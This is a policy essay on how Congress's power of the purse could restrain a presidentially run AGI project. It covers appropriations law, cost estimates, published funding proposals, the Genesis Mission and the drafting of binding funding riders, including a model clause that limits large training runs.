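# Congress's power of the purse as a check on an AGI project run by the president

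## How federal money reaches a project and where Congress can stop it

The power of the purse is the United States Congress's authority to decide whether the federal government spends money, how much, and on what. Congress uses it to control spending on everything from school grants to wars. It could do the same if a president set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or to take control of an AGI that companies had built.

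In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and considers an extreme version, in which the government pulls AGI development into one project under its direct control. The legal basis might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. A government AGI project that answers to the president is an executive AGI project, whether an agency runs it or hires companies to do the work. It would need money for chips, electricity, buildings and staff. In Federalist 58, which White quotes in *What Is Congress's Power of the Purse?*, James Madison called the power of the purse the "most compleat and effectual weapon" that the people's representatives could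 hold.

### The Appropriations Clause

The basic rule is the Appropriations Clause in Article I, section 9 of the Constitution: "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ..." An appropriation is a law that allows money to leave the Treasury for a stated purpose, usually up to a stated amount and until a stated date.

Congress's power to spend comes not from the Appropriations Clause but from other parts of the Constitution, which let it tax and spend for the general welfare, raise armies, and so on. The Supreme Court made this point in 2024, in a case about how a consumer-protection agency gets its funds. The clause limits the government as a whole, but in practice it mainly limits the president, whose branch makes most of the payments. As a result, no power the president holds, even one that comes from the Constitution itself, can move money out of the Treasury without an appropriation,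 according to *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

A president might argue that the commander in chief's powers include building a military AI system without anyone's approval. Even if the courts agreed, an AGI project would still need an appropriation before it could pay for any chips.

### One dollar, from law to payment

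A dollar that a federal agency spent renting computing power for an executive AGI project would go through five steps, of which Congress decides only the first two.

The first step is authorisation, in which Congress passes a law that creates or continues a programme and sets out what the agency may do. For the military, this is mostly the annual National Defense Authorization Act. An authorising law normally provides no money. House and Senate rules call for such a law, but the Constitution does not require one. Congress can fund an activity without it, so a missing authorisation is a weaker barrier than it sounds.

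The next step is the appropriation, a second law that both houses must pass and the president must sign, unless two thirds of each house override a veto. This law gives the agency "budget authority", which is legal permission to make financial commitments. The Treasury then records the amount and the law behind it on what the Congressional Research Service calls an appropriations warrant. Congress has the most control at the appropriation stage. It can refuse the money, cap the total, or attach a condition (a rider) that forbids the agency to use the money for AGI.

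Congress has much less control over the money once the law is in force. It has handed the decision to the executive branch and can take it back only by passing another law. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can require an agency to notify a committee before using the money in a certain way, but it probably cannot require the committee's approval.

After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, decides when the agency can use it and sometimes on what terms. This step, called apportionment, was originally meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ended. OMB releases the money in portions, generally by quarter or by project. It can also add footnotes that make the money usable only after some event, such as an action by the agency.

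The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* recounts Congress's efforts to keep this step public. A 2022 law required OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days, and Congress made the requirement permanent the next year. In March 2025 OMB took the site down, saying the documents contained sensitive and "predecisional" information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and legal office of Congress, replied that apportionments legally bind agencies and so cannot be predecisional. A federal judge ordered OMB to restore the site that July. The postings matter here because an apportionment can be an early sign that money is going to a project, before the agency signs any contract.

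The money is obligated when the agency signs the contract for computing power, which gives the government a legal duty to pay. Most spending limits apply at this step. Agency officials choose the contractor and decide how to divide the money among the activities the appropriation covers. After the signing, the money is no longer available for other uses, and the company may have a right to it that a court will enforce, although agencies can end procurement contracts for their own convenience.

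The last step is payment, which budget documents call an outlay. The agency pays bills as they arrive, sometimes years later. Once an appropriation expires, it cannot fund new commitments, but it can still pay for old ones over the next five fiscal years. A contract signed with one-year money for fiscal 2026 could therefore draw payments until 30 September 2031. If Congress only declines to provide new money, contracts the agency has already signed continue. To stop the work sooner, a limit has to cover payments as well as new commitments.

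### How long money lasts and how closely Congress describes it

How strong a check the yearly vote provides depends on how long the money stays available. One-year money, which mostly funds federal salaries, allows new commitments during a single fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. Multi-year money allows them for a longer fixed period, normally two years for the Pentagon's research and development accounts. No-year money stays available until the agency has spent it. The Department of Energy's science account, which pays for supercomputers at the national laboratories, is funded this way.

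The Constitution limits appropriations for the army to two years but sets no time limit on others. Annual appropriations have been the usual practice since the First Congress, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Appropriations Process*, but the Constitution does not require them. Some benefits, such as Social Security, have permanent appropriations. Congress can choose to give up its yearly leverage over an activity, and an AGI project with a large no-year balance could outlast the majority that created it.

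The wording of an appropriation matters as much as its duration. Congress usually grants lump sums, such as a single amount for several grant programmes under one education law, which the department then divides. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, when nothing in the statute restricts the division. A line item ties money to something specific, as in 2019, when Congress provided $1.375 billion for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley.

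An agency with a lump sum for "research" could perhaps start a modest AGI project without asking Congress for anything, provided the work fit the stated purpose. It might also shift money between purposes within the same account (reprogramming), usually after notifying the relevant congressional committees. Moving money between accounts (a transfer) requires specific authority in law.

A continuing resolution is a stopgap that keeps agencies running, generally at existing funding levels, when Congress has not finished its annual bills. The House cleared the current one on 1 September 2026 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it expires on 11 December. Neither chamber has completed the 12 annual bills, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expects another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government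 shutdown looms*). Stopgaps usually bar agencies from starting activities that had no money the year before, but a project already under way keeps its funding with little new debate.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending laws by simple majority. A party that holds both houses and the presidency can use it to fund a programme without votes from the other party. The 2025 tax law, which Republicans passed this way, included about $175 billion for the military, and in 2026 the administration asked for another $350 billion through the same procedure, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Much of the 2025 money remains available for new commitments until September 2029, after the current president's term ends.

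### Spending without permission and refusing to spend

A president can defy Congress's power of the purse by spending money that Congress has not granted or by withholding money that it has granted. Congress has passed a separate statute to address each, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. The Antideficiency Act prohibits commitments and payments beyond what an appropriation allows, and the Impoundment Control Act restricts the withholding of appropriated money.

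The main worry with an executive AGI project is unauthorised spending, where Congress refuses the money or forbids its use and the White House pays for the project anyway. Most of the spending disputes of 2025 and 2026, however, have been about withholding money. In *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight*, published in The Regulatory Review, the George Washington University law professor Jonathan Cedarbaum cites a count of more than 160 lawsuits over the administration's bid for control of federal spending. The two Supreme Court orders he discusses in detail both concern cancelled grants, one involving more than 100 teacher-training grants from the Department of Education and the other research grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Court let the cancellations stand while the cases went on, largely because it thought the claims for money belonged in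 a different court. Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price call the wider pattern, in which the executive claims authority to condition, delay or cancel spending, *Appropriations Presidentialism* (2025).

These cases don't directly show how an AGI cutoff would fare. A university that loses a grant has an obvious injury and a reason to sue. When an agency spends money Congress never gave it, the contractor benefits and has no reason to sue, and it is far from clear who else can. The constitutional text is also different, because the Appropriations Clause forbids drawing money without an appropriation but has no similar language about refusing to spend it. So if the administration won a broad right to withhold funds, that would not give it a right to spend money Congress had denied.

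Withholding could still matter for secondary parts of a project. Congress might fund inspectors or independent safety tests, and a president who found them a nuisance could hold back the money.

### Why inaction favours Congress

If Congress passed an ordinary ban to end an executive AGI project, the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), which very few controversial measures get.

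Now suppose the project is funded by one-year appropriations. On 30 September its authority to make new commitments expires, and only a new law can renew it. If either house refuses to pass one, the president can't use a veto to keep the authority alive. A bare majority can block the bill in the House, and 41 members can block it in the Senate, where an ordinary spending bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The project's supporters, rather than its opponents, now have to assemble a coalition.

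The British Parliament developed the practice of annual grants so that it would always have some leverage over the crown, according to an explainer on ArcaMax. *Congress's Vital Power of the Purse*, published on the legal blog Take Care, makes a similar argument about Congress. Congress has spent most of a century delegating authority to the executive branch, and presidents have claimed still more in foreign affairs, but they must keep returning to Congress for money. Much of the law of federal spending rests on the same assumption. In the traditional view that *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes, the annual process is the "principal check on the Executive Branch", which is partly why judges have mostly stayed out of spending disputes. If Congress fails to use this check, there may be little else to restrain the executive branch.

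Other checks look weaker. Congress might once have put AGI work under a commission whose members the president could not fire at will. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in place an order that keeps a Federal Reserve governor in office while her case continues. It relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AGI agency would have no such tradition. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it has already delegated, as Justice Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter*.

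The war with Iran has tested the argument in practice. After American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026, Senate Democrats repeatedly forced votes on stopping the war. On the tenth attempt, on 23 June, the Senate voted 50 to 48, with two Republicans absent, to pass a war powers resolution that the House had already approved. The resolution did not go to the president or carry the full force of law. Within two days Senate Republicans reversed course in a late-night vote, after Trump berated them at a meeting, as ABC News reported in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026).

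By December the Democrats had more leverage, because Republicans needed some of their votes in the Senate to renew government funding before the 11 December deadline. A group of Democratic senators proposed banning the use of funds for offensive operations against Iran until Congress authorises them, and offered in return to support billions of dollars to restock American weapons. "This is the only choice we have," Senator Tim Kaine said, according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026). The funding deadline brought the White House into talks over limits on the war, and at least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley, called the proposal sensible. As of 5 December there was no deal.

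The same negotiation shows where this power is weak. One house can refuse money on its own, but a restriction in a spending bill has to become law, so Trump would have to sign this one. The draft leaves room for defensive operations, and Trump has repeatedly described the whole war as defensive. Kaine also conceded that stopping a war through the purse is something Congress "doesn't do". White cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Ronald Cass that the power works only if Congress is willing to use it.

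Refusing to fund an AGI project could also block unrelated spending. The project's money would normally sit in the same bill as the rest of the Pentagon's or the Department of Energy's, so a chamber that refused to fund it might have to hold up everything else in the bill. Another funding lapse in December would be the third of 2026. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, doubts that threatening a shutdown over Iran is worthwhile. "Shutting the government down does not end the war," she said (Rainey, 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*).

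Congress can withhold money by doing nothing only if it has not yet granted that money. If a project already holds multi-year, no-year or reconciliation funds, inaction leaves them in place. Congress would have to pass a bill to cancel them, and if the president vetoed it, the project's opponents would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto.

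## What an AGI project would cost and how published proposals would pay for it

Congress's leverage over an AGI project depends partly on the project's cost. An agency that needs a few billion dollars a year might find most of it in accounts it already controls, but one that needs hundreds of billions has to ask Congress for a new law or get someone else to pay. None of the main published proposals for an American AGI project includes an itemised budget, so the estimate below uses round-number assumptions about prices in late 2026.

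### A rough annual bill

Most of the money would go on computing power, which the AI industry measures by the electricity a data centre can draw. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The estimate assumes that such a site costs $50 billion to build and fill with chips, and that renting the same capacity from a cloud company costs $12 billion a year, including electricity. It also assumes that each technical employee costs $1.5 million a year, because the project would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and that security, testing and inspection add 10% to the computing bill.

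In the low case, an agency rents half a gigawatt and hires 500 people. In the middle case, it rents one gigawatt while it builds a two-gigawatt site over two years. That site would cost $100 billion. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to train models on a computing cluster costing about that much by 2027 or 2028. In the high case, the government builds six gigawatts every year.

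| Annual cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | 0.5 GW: $6bn | 1 GW: $12bn | 2 GW: $24bn |
| New data centres with chips | none | 1 GW a year: $50bn | 6 GW a year: $300bn |
| Technical staff | 500: $0.75bn | 2,000: $3bn | 5,000: $7.5bn |
| Security, testing and inspection | $0.6bn | $6.2bn | $32.4bn |
| **Total** | **about $7bn** | **about $71bn** | **about $364bn** |

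The total depends mostly on how many gigawatts the project uses. If computing cost 20% less than assumed, the middle case would still come to about $58 billion, and doubling everyone's pay would add only $3 billion.

A single training run is much cheaper than a standing project. Using half a gigawatt for 100 days would cost about $1.6 billion ($6 billion × 100/365). Taking control of a model that a company had already trained might cost the government even less.

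Running a finished site also costs far less than building it. One gigawatt for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Electricity and staff for the two-gigawatt site in the middle case would cost about $4.4 billion a year, before maintenance and security. The chips would eventually need replacing, but the site could run for several years on a small fraction of what it cost to build. Congress therefore has the most financial leverage before and during construction.

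The high case is close to the one published estimate that gives a yearly figure. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) start from the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That was almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress normally sets each year. They expect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, to cost "significantly more" because of the extra security and oversight. Their estimate probably overstates what a project would need at 2025 prices, since the companies spend much of that money on serving customers. But the companies have raised their spending a lot since then, and a project that tried to keep pace with all of them would have to do the same.

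The low case would cost a little less than the $8.53 billion that the House's fiscal 2027 bill would give the Energy Department's Office of Science, so an agency might pay for much of it by cutting existing research. The middle case is larger than the entire energy and water bill, which totals $58.5 billion according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). A project of that size would be very hard to fund without Congress noticing. The high case is about as much as the $350 billion the administration requested for the military through reconciliation in 2026.

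### Who would pay

The best-known request for public money is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission recommends that Congress "establish and fund" a programme to acquire AGI and give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and "associated funding" for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The request is also one of the vaguest, with no amount or end date. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would need "contract vehicles with AI companies", but that the commission "sort of left that to the executive branch".

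The commission also wants the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before other orders. The rating could get the project its chips sooner but would not provide the money to buy them.

In a forecast rather than a funding request, Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating "trillions for chips and power". The work might go through ordinary defence contracts, or through a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. One trillion dollars would pay for nearly three years of the high case. He cites the Covid pandemic as a precedent, when Congress approved trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP, within weeks of the country shutting down. That shows how fast Congress can move in an emergency, but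 an AGI project would be harder to vote for, because most of the money would go to a handful of companies, while much of the pandemic money went to households and businesses in every district.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from a technology think tank, expects a much lower cost, though it gives no figures for the cost or the funding. It proposes running several AGI "moonshots" in parallel and says this can be done "at an affordable cost" because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. In the short term, the government would create unspecified "funding vehicle(s)" to pay for the programmes in full. In the longer term, a national infrastructure bank would offer loans, guarantees and equity investments, partly to reduce "reliance on limited federal funds".

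Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They think Congress would appropriate enough only after alarming demonstrations of what AI can do, and by then it would probably be too late to start a secure project. Under their proposal, investors would keep paying to make the AI more capable, in return for a share of the profits from models that are safe to sell, and perhaps for tax breaks. The government would fund security, research on controlling the AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to support.

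This division of costs would weaken the power of the purse, though it might make sense for the budget. If Congress cut off the money, the guards, inspectors and safety researchers would lose their funding, while investors could keep funding the more dangerous work. To stop the whole project, Congress would have to restrict what the government and its contractors do, as well as what the government spends.

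### What multiyear money changes

Harris and Harris want Congress to provide no-year money, and the commission's request for multiyear authority has a similar purpose. The practical argument for both is that data centres take years to plan and build. A supplier of chips or transformers may need a firm order long before delivery, and an agency with one-year money can't commit funds that Congress has not yet approved. Harris and Harris write that a superintelligence project "can't afford to have its funding frozen" by stopgap funding bills every year.

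"Multiyear contracting authority" could mean two arrangements, which affect the yearly vote differently. Congress could appropriate the full amount at the start and let the agency commit it over several years. In the middle case, Congress would approve about $142 billion for two years in one vote. It could instead let the agency sign a contract for several years' work but appropriate only the first year's money. Procurement law already allows some contracts like this, generally for up to five years. If Congress refuses a later instalment, the contract ends, but the government may owe the company a cancellation payment.

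If Congress appropriates all the money at the start, it doesn't vote on the project's funding again in the second year. If members turn against the project after seeing the first year's results, they will probably need a veto-proof majority to take back the unspent money.

If Congress pays in instalments, it keeps its vote on later funding, but refusing that funding becomes expensive. Suppose the contract for the $100 billion site includes a $20 billion cancellation payment. After the first year, Congress would have to choose between spending another $50 billion to finish the data centre and spending $20 billion to abandon it half built. Many members who had opposed the project at the start would probably vote to finish it.

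Harris and Harris acknowledge that no-year money is hard to get because Congress "gives up some of its power" by granting it. Their argument for it is strong for buildings and power equipment, which an agency can't sensibly buy one year at a time. It is much weaker for salaries, electricity and rented computing power, where annual funding is normal. If Congress gave long-lasting money only for construction, it would still vote each year on the money needed to run the site. However, $4.4 billion is small enough that the White House might look for it elsewhere.

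### Conditions and reports to Congress

The proposals that ask for money, or expect Congress to provide it, say little about what Congress should get in return. The commission's AGI recommendation contains no conditions or reporting requirement. The commission doesn't seem to oppose reporting in general, since another of its key recommendations is a law requiring the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licenses an export to a company on its trade blacklist.

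The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo describes its programmes as "accountable to the President". A general would lead the main computing site, under the president's AI czar, and a steering committee would report directly to the president. The memo does not provide for any reports to Congress.

Aschenbrenner thinks Congress will have to be involved, both because of the project's cost and "for checks-and-balances". He notes that Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Confirmation would give senators some influence over who runs the project, but none over how those officials spend the money. Harris and Harris go further on oversight: they want independent approval of major decisions, overseers who can talk directly to the researchers, and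 leaders who answer to elected representatives. But in their section on funding, they attach no conditions to the money and require no reports to Congress.

Two papers concerned mainly with safety contain detailed plans for oversight but almost nothing about money. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts, with legal authority from an act of Congress, to approve or block each training run that uses more computing power than any before it. The board would also decide whether the project could use a new model for its own research. GAO and an inspector general would audit the project. If the project were a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon inspector general would report findings to Congress twice a year, and the findings would become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. Because few auditors know much about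 AI, the paper suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

The paper doesn't link the board's decisions to the project's funding. If the project started a training run that the board had refused to approve, it would still receive its money. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss board members who refused approval. A law that released money for a training run only after the board approved it would give the board more power, provided the president couldn't replace its members with more agreeable ones.

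Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) avoiding a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a president or a few officials with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to seize power. If the government centralises the work, the report recommends a public-private partnership over nationalisation, with oversight from legislative committees and courts and no official able to decide too much alone. Its list of requirements for a centralised project does not cover funding.

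Forethought recommends using the terms of government contracts to make AI companies adopt safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties in their models. This is a form of control through money, and it might restrain a company's chief executive. But executive agencies write and enforce those terms, so the terms are unlikely to restrain the president unless Congress puts them into law.

### The Genesis Mission

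The closest existing programme to an executive AGI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition" but does not mention AGI. To speed up scientific research, the department must combine federal datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing into a single platform that can train large AI models and run AI agents. An AGI project would need many of the same resources on a larger scale.

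The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) provides no money. The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, including for the goal of demonstrating a first version of the platform within 270 days and for prize competitions for companies. A clause near the end makes the whole order subject to appropriations. This wording mostly restates the Appropriations Clause.

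The limit to "available appropriations" is fairly loose, because these can include a lump sum that the department already has for research. The order also gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify computing resources that the government already had or could get through industry partners. The mission could therefore begin without Congress voting on whether it should exist.

The order doesn't require any reports to Congress either. The energy secretary reports each year to the president, through the White House science adviser and the director of OMB. The report has to cover the platform's capabilities, its research results and its partnerships with companies, but it doesn't have to include the mission's spending. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the order gives Congress no formal role. Congressional committees can still demand information if they know what to ask for.

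Congress has so far supported the research while resisting part of the administration's plan for organising it. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the administration proposed moving $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a new AI and quantum office, the Office of AIQ. The energy and water bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May 2026 included no money for the new office, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee. Under the bill, the Office of Science would receive $1.39 billion more than requested and $275 million more than in 2026.

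The same bill would raise spending that supports AI while cutting or moving money for renewable energy, according to *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026), so the refusal to fund the office was not a vote against government AI. It also does not stop the work the office would have done, because the Office of Science already pays for the laboratories' supercomputers and can carry on much of the same research with its own money.

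Another instruction from the House appropriators may matter more. They directed the department to keep Genesis projects consistent with the original purpose of the programmes that pay for them, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. If the department followed this instruction, a programme that Congress funded to study fusion could pay for an AI model of fusion reactions, but not for a general-purpose system with little connection to fusion. The instruction would limit a computing programme less, because training a large model is already close to its purpose.

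The House Appropriations Committee formally sent its bill, *H.R. 9022* (2026), to the full House on 22 May. Members who delayed it to get stricter limits on the Genesis Mission would also delay $27.1 billion for the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) shows that the bill also funds the Army Corps of Engineers' dams and waterways and the regulator of nuclear power plants.

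Delay might not stop the mission, since Genesis work already under way could continue under a stopgap. A stopgap's usual ban on new activities would be more of an obstacle to the proposed Office of AIQ, which House appropriators have not yet agreed to fund.

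## Writing funding limits that bind

Lawyers at the agency, OMB and the Justice Department, all of whom work for the president, will interpret any limit that Congress puts on an AGI project. If the wording leaves room for the project to continue, they will probably find it, and a court may not correct them for years, if it hears the case at all. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a reason to draft such limits early: a government AGI project will probably take shape in a crisis, when officials use whatever templates already exist.

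### The drafting choices

Congress can fund an activity through a line item or as part of a lump sum. The House's fiscal 2027 defence spending bill (House Appropriations Committee, *H.R. 9495*, 2026) does both. It gives the Pentagon's central offices and agencies a lump sum of $64.2 billion for operations. Within that sum, "not less than" $65 million must go to the APEX Accelerators programme, and "not more than" $2.98 million may go to a fund for military commanders. Other amounts are "available only for" a stated purpose, and GAO treats that wording as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

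Members of Congress who dislike an AGI project can restrict it more by giving it a small line item than by leaving it out of the bill. Under a long-standing GAO rule, when Congress provides a specific appropriation for a purpose, the agency can't add to it from a general one. If the project had its own $2 billion appropriation, the agency could not lawfully add money from its research budget once the $2 billion ran out. If the bill didn't mention the project, the agency could argue that building AGI is research and fund it from that budget.

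Money in an annual spending law lasts one year unless the law sets a different period. A draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gives a trade agency $590 million, of which $102 million lasts until September 2028. H.R. 9495 limits the CIA's money to one year but makes exceptions, including a second year for "advanced research and development acquisition". The CIA would probably claim that exception for an AGI programme.

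A flat ban usually begins with the words "none of the funds". One in H.R. 9495 bars the Air Force from using the money to retire the C-40, a military passenger jet, to "prepare to retire" it or to put it in storage. The ban on preparation matters because if a rider forbade only the training of an AGI model, the agency could still spend most of the money building the data centre.

Congress can also hold money back until a report or certification arrives. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, *S. 4784* (2026), does this repeatedly. One section restricts the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) links such clauses to Congress's frustration with the Pentagon. These clauses work well for getting information but less well for stopping something,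 because the agency can write a thin report and collect the money.

A certification requirement is somewhat stronger, since a named official has to vouch for something specific. But H.R. 9495 lets the defense secretary waive one limit on research money by certifying that a waiver is in the "national security interest", and a secretary who believed the country was in a race to AGI would certify that immediately.

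A cap allows an activity but limits its size. H.R. 9495 caps total spending by the Army, Navy, Air Force and the Pentagon's central offices on "emergencies and extraordinary expenses" at about $72 million. At the prices assumed earlier, that would rent half a gigawatt of computing power for just over four days. A dollar cap on computing gets looser over time because the same sum buys more each year. A company could also make the same sum buy more by offering the government a steep discount.

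Finally, Congress must choose when the limit ends. A restriction in an annual spending law normally lapses with the fiscal year, unless a word such as "hereafter" shows that Congress meant it to last. The restriction may also start late if Congress passes the law after the fiscal year begins. Congress did not enact the fiscal 2026 defence appropriations until 3 February 2026, four months into the year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

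*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests that detailed rules on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. That makes sense for technical rules that quickly become outdated. But a ban on AGI training with the same end date would lapse unless both houses and the president renewed it. It would be safer to leave the ban without an end date and put one on any permission to train AGI.

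### "This or any other Act"

The wording of a funding limit can determine which money it covers, as two neighbouring sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8495* show. One bars money "made available by this or any other Act" from paying for a free government tax-filing service. The next stops the tax agency from using "funds in this Act" to buy guns or ammunition above its 2022 levels. If the agency has money left from an earlier law, only the ban on the filing service applies to that money.

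An AGI project could well have money from earlier laws. Almost a year after the 2025 tax law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the military money in it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A rider limited to "this Act" would not have applied to the other half, although Congress had set much of it aside for ships, munitions and other purposes.

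A lawyer could argue that even the phrase "this or any other Act" doesn't cover laws Congress has yet to pass, or money that no Act provides, such as private funds like those officials used to get around the Boland Amendments in the 1980s. A drafter should also put the limit in the appropriations law itself, because GAO and the Justice Department disagree over whether the Antideficiency Act's penalties apply to funding limits in other laws.

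### Why committee reports do not bind

The reports that accompany spending bills often contain more detailed instructions than the bills do. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, which the Indian Health Service ran and paid for from a lump-sum appropriation. Congress had heard about the programme for years but had never mentioned it in an appropriations statute. When the agency ended it to move the resources to a national programme, some of the children sued.

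The Court ruled unanimously for the agency. It said that instructions in committee reports about how an agency should spend money do "not establish any legal requirements". An agency would not break the law by ignoring them, though it might face political consequences.

Agencies usually follow these instructions anyway, because they need the same committees' help the next year. An AGI project with several years' money and the president's personal backing would have less reason to comply. The House appropriators' instruction to keep Genesis Mission projects within the original purpose of their funding would become binding in its own right only if the final law repeated it.

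Congress can make the spending amounts in a report binding by incorporating them into the law. One military construction bill provides $32.4 million for Air Force projects "in the amounts, specified in the table" in the accompanying report. If the bill is enacted, this reference would make the table part of the law.

### A model clause

A first attempt at a limit on AGI training might read:

> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used for a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations until an independent auditor has reviewed the project.

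The threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws two kilowatts, including cooling. Half a gigawatt of these chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The clause therefore seems to cover the $1.6 billion training run described earlier, but the project's lawyers could easily get around it.

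| Wording | How a hostile lawyer would read it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "made available by this Act" | Money from the 2025 tax law is free to use. | "this or any other Act, whenever enacted, and any other amount available to a federal agency" |
| "used for" | The agency pays for the building and electricity, and a company pays for the run. | "obligated or expended, directly or indirectly, to prepare for, carry out or support" |
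| "a training run" | Three runs of 0.75 × 10²⁷ operations are each below the limit, even if each continues from the last. | "the total used to produce a model, including any model it builds on" |
| "operations" | Low-precision arithmetic counts for less. | "arithmetic operations at any precision" |
| "independent auditor" | Another office in the same department is independent of the project. | "the Comptroller General" |
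| "has reviewed the project" | A review that finds serious dangers is still a review, and one review covers every later run. | "a law enacted after the audit specifically provides funds for that run" |

With these changes, the clause would read:

> (a) No funds made available by this or any other Act, whenever enacted, and no other amount available to a federal agency, may be obligated or expended, directly or indirectly, to prepare for, carry out or support a covered training run, unless the Comptroller General has reported to Congress on that run and a law enacted after the report specifically provides funds for it.
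>
> (b) A covered training run is any training, by any method and in any number of stages, that brings the total arithmetic operations used to produce a model above 10²⁷, counting operations at any precision and including those used to produce any model it builds on.
>
> (c) This section applies in this fiscal year and hereafter, and no official may waive it.

This version is harder to evade, but it covers too much. An agency that buys a chatbot subscription indirectly supports the company's next training run. The project's lawyers would argue that Congress can't have meant to ban all such purchases, so the whole clause should be read narrowly. A real statute would need exceptions for ordinary commercial purchases, safety testing and the audit itself.

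The threshold would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Congress could add a trigger based on what a model can do. S. 4656, a Senate bill, lists "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" among worrying model behaviours. But such a trigger works only if someone tests for the behaviour, and the people running the project may not want to.

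The drafter also has to be careful about who applies a definition. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a "high-consequence" AI application as a use that the defense secretary "designates" as risky. The bill gives examples, including nuclear command and cyber operations, but a lawyer could argue that none of them counts until the secretary designates it.

The model clause has a larger gap because it limits only training and would not stop the president from taking over a model that a company had already trained. To prevent that, Congress would have to separately ban the use of funds to acquire, operate or take control of any model above the threshold.

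The clause also delays the project. If Congress took three months to pass the law, the wait would be about as long as the run itself. Supporters would say the delay could let China take the lead, which is a serious objection for a project meant to win a race. A milder clause could release the money 60 days after the audit unless Congress passed a law to stop it. But the president could veto that law, so the milder clause mostly gives Congress time and information.

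### Constitutional objections

Congress can't use a spending law to punish particular people. In 1943, after Representative Martin Dies accused dozens of federal employees of subversion, Congress barred the government from using any appropriation to pay the salaries of three of them: Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. The three kept working for a time and then sued for their pay. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), Congress's lawyer argued that the ban was an ordinary spending decision that courts could not review. The Supreme Court struck it down as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes people without a trial.

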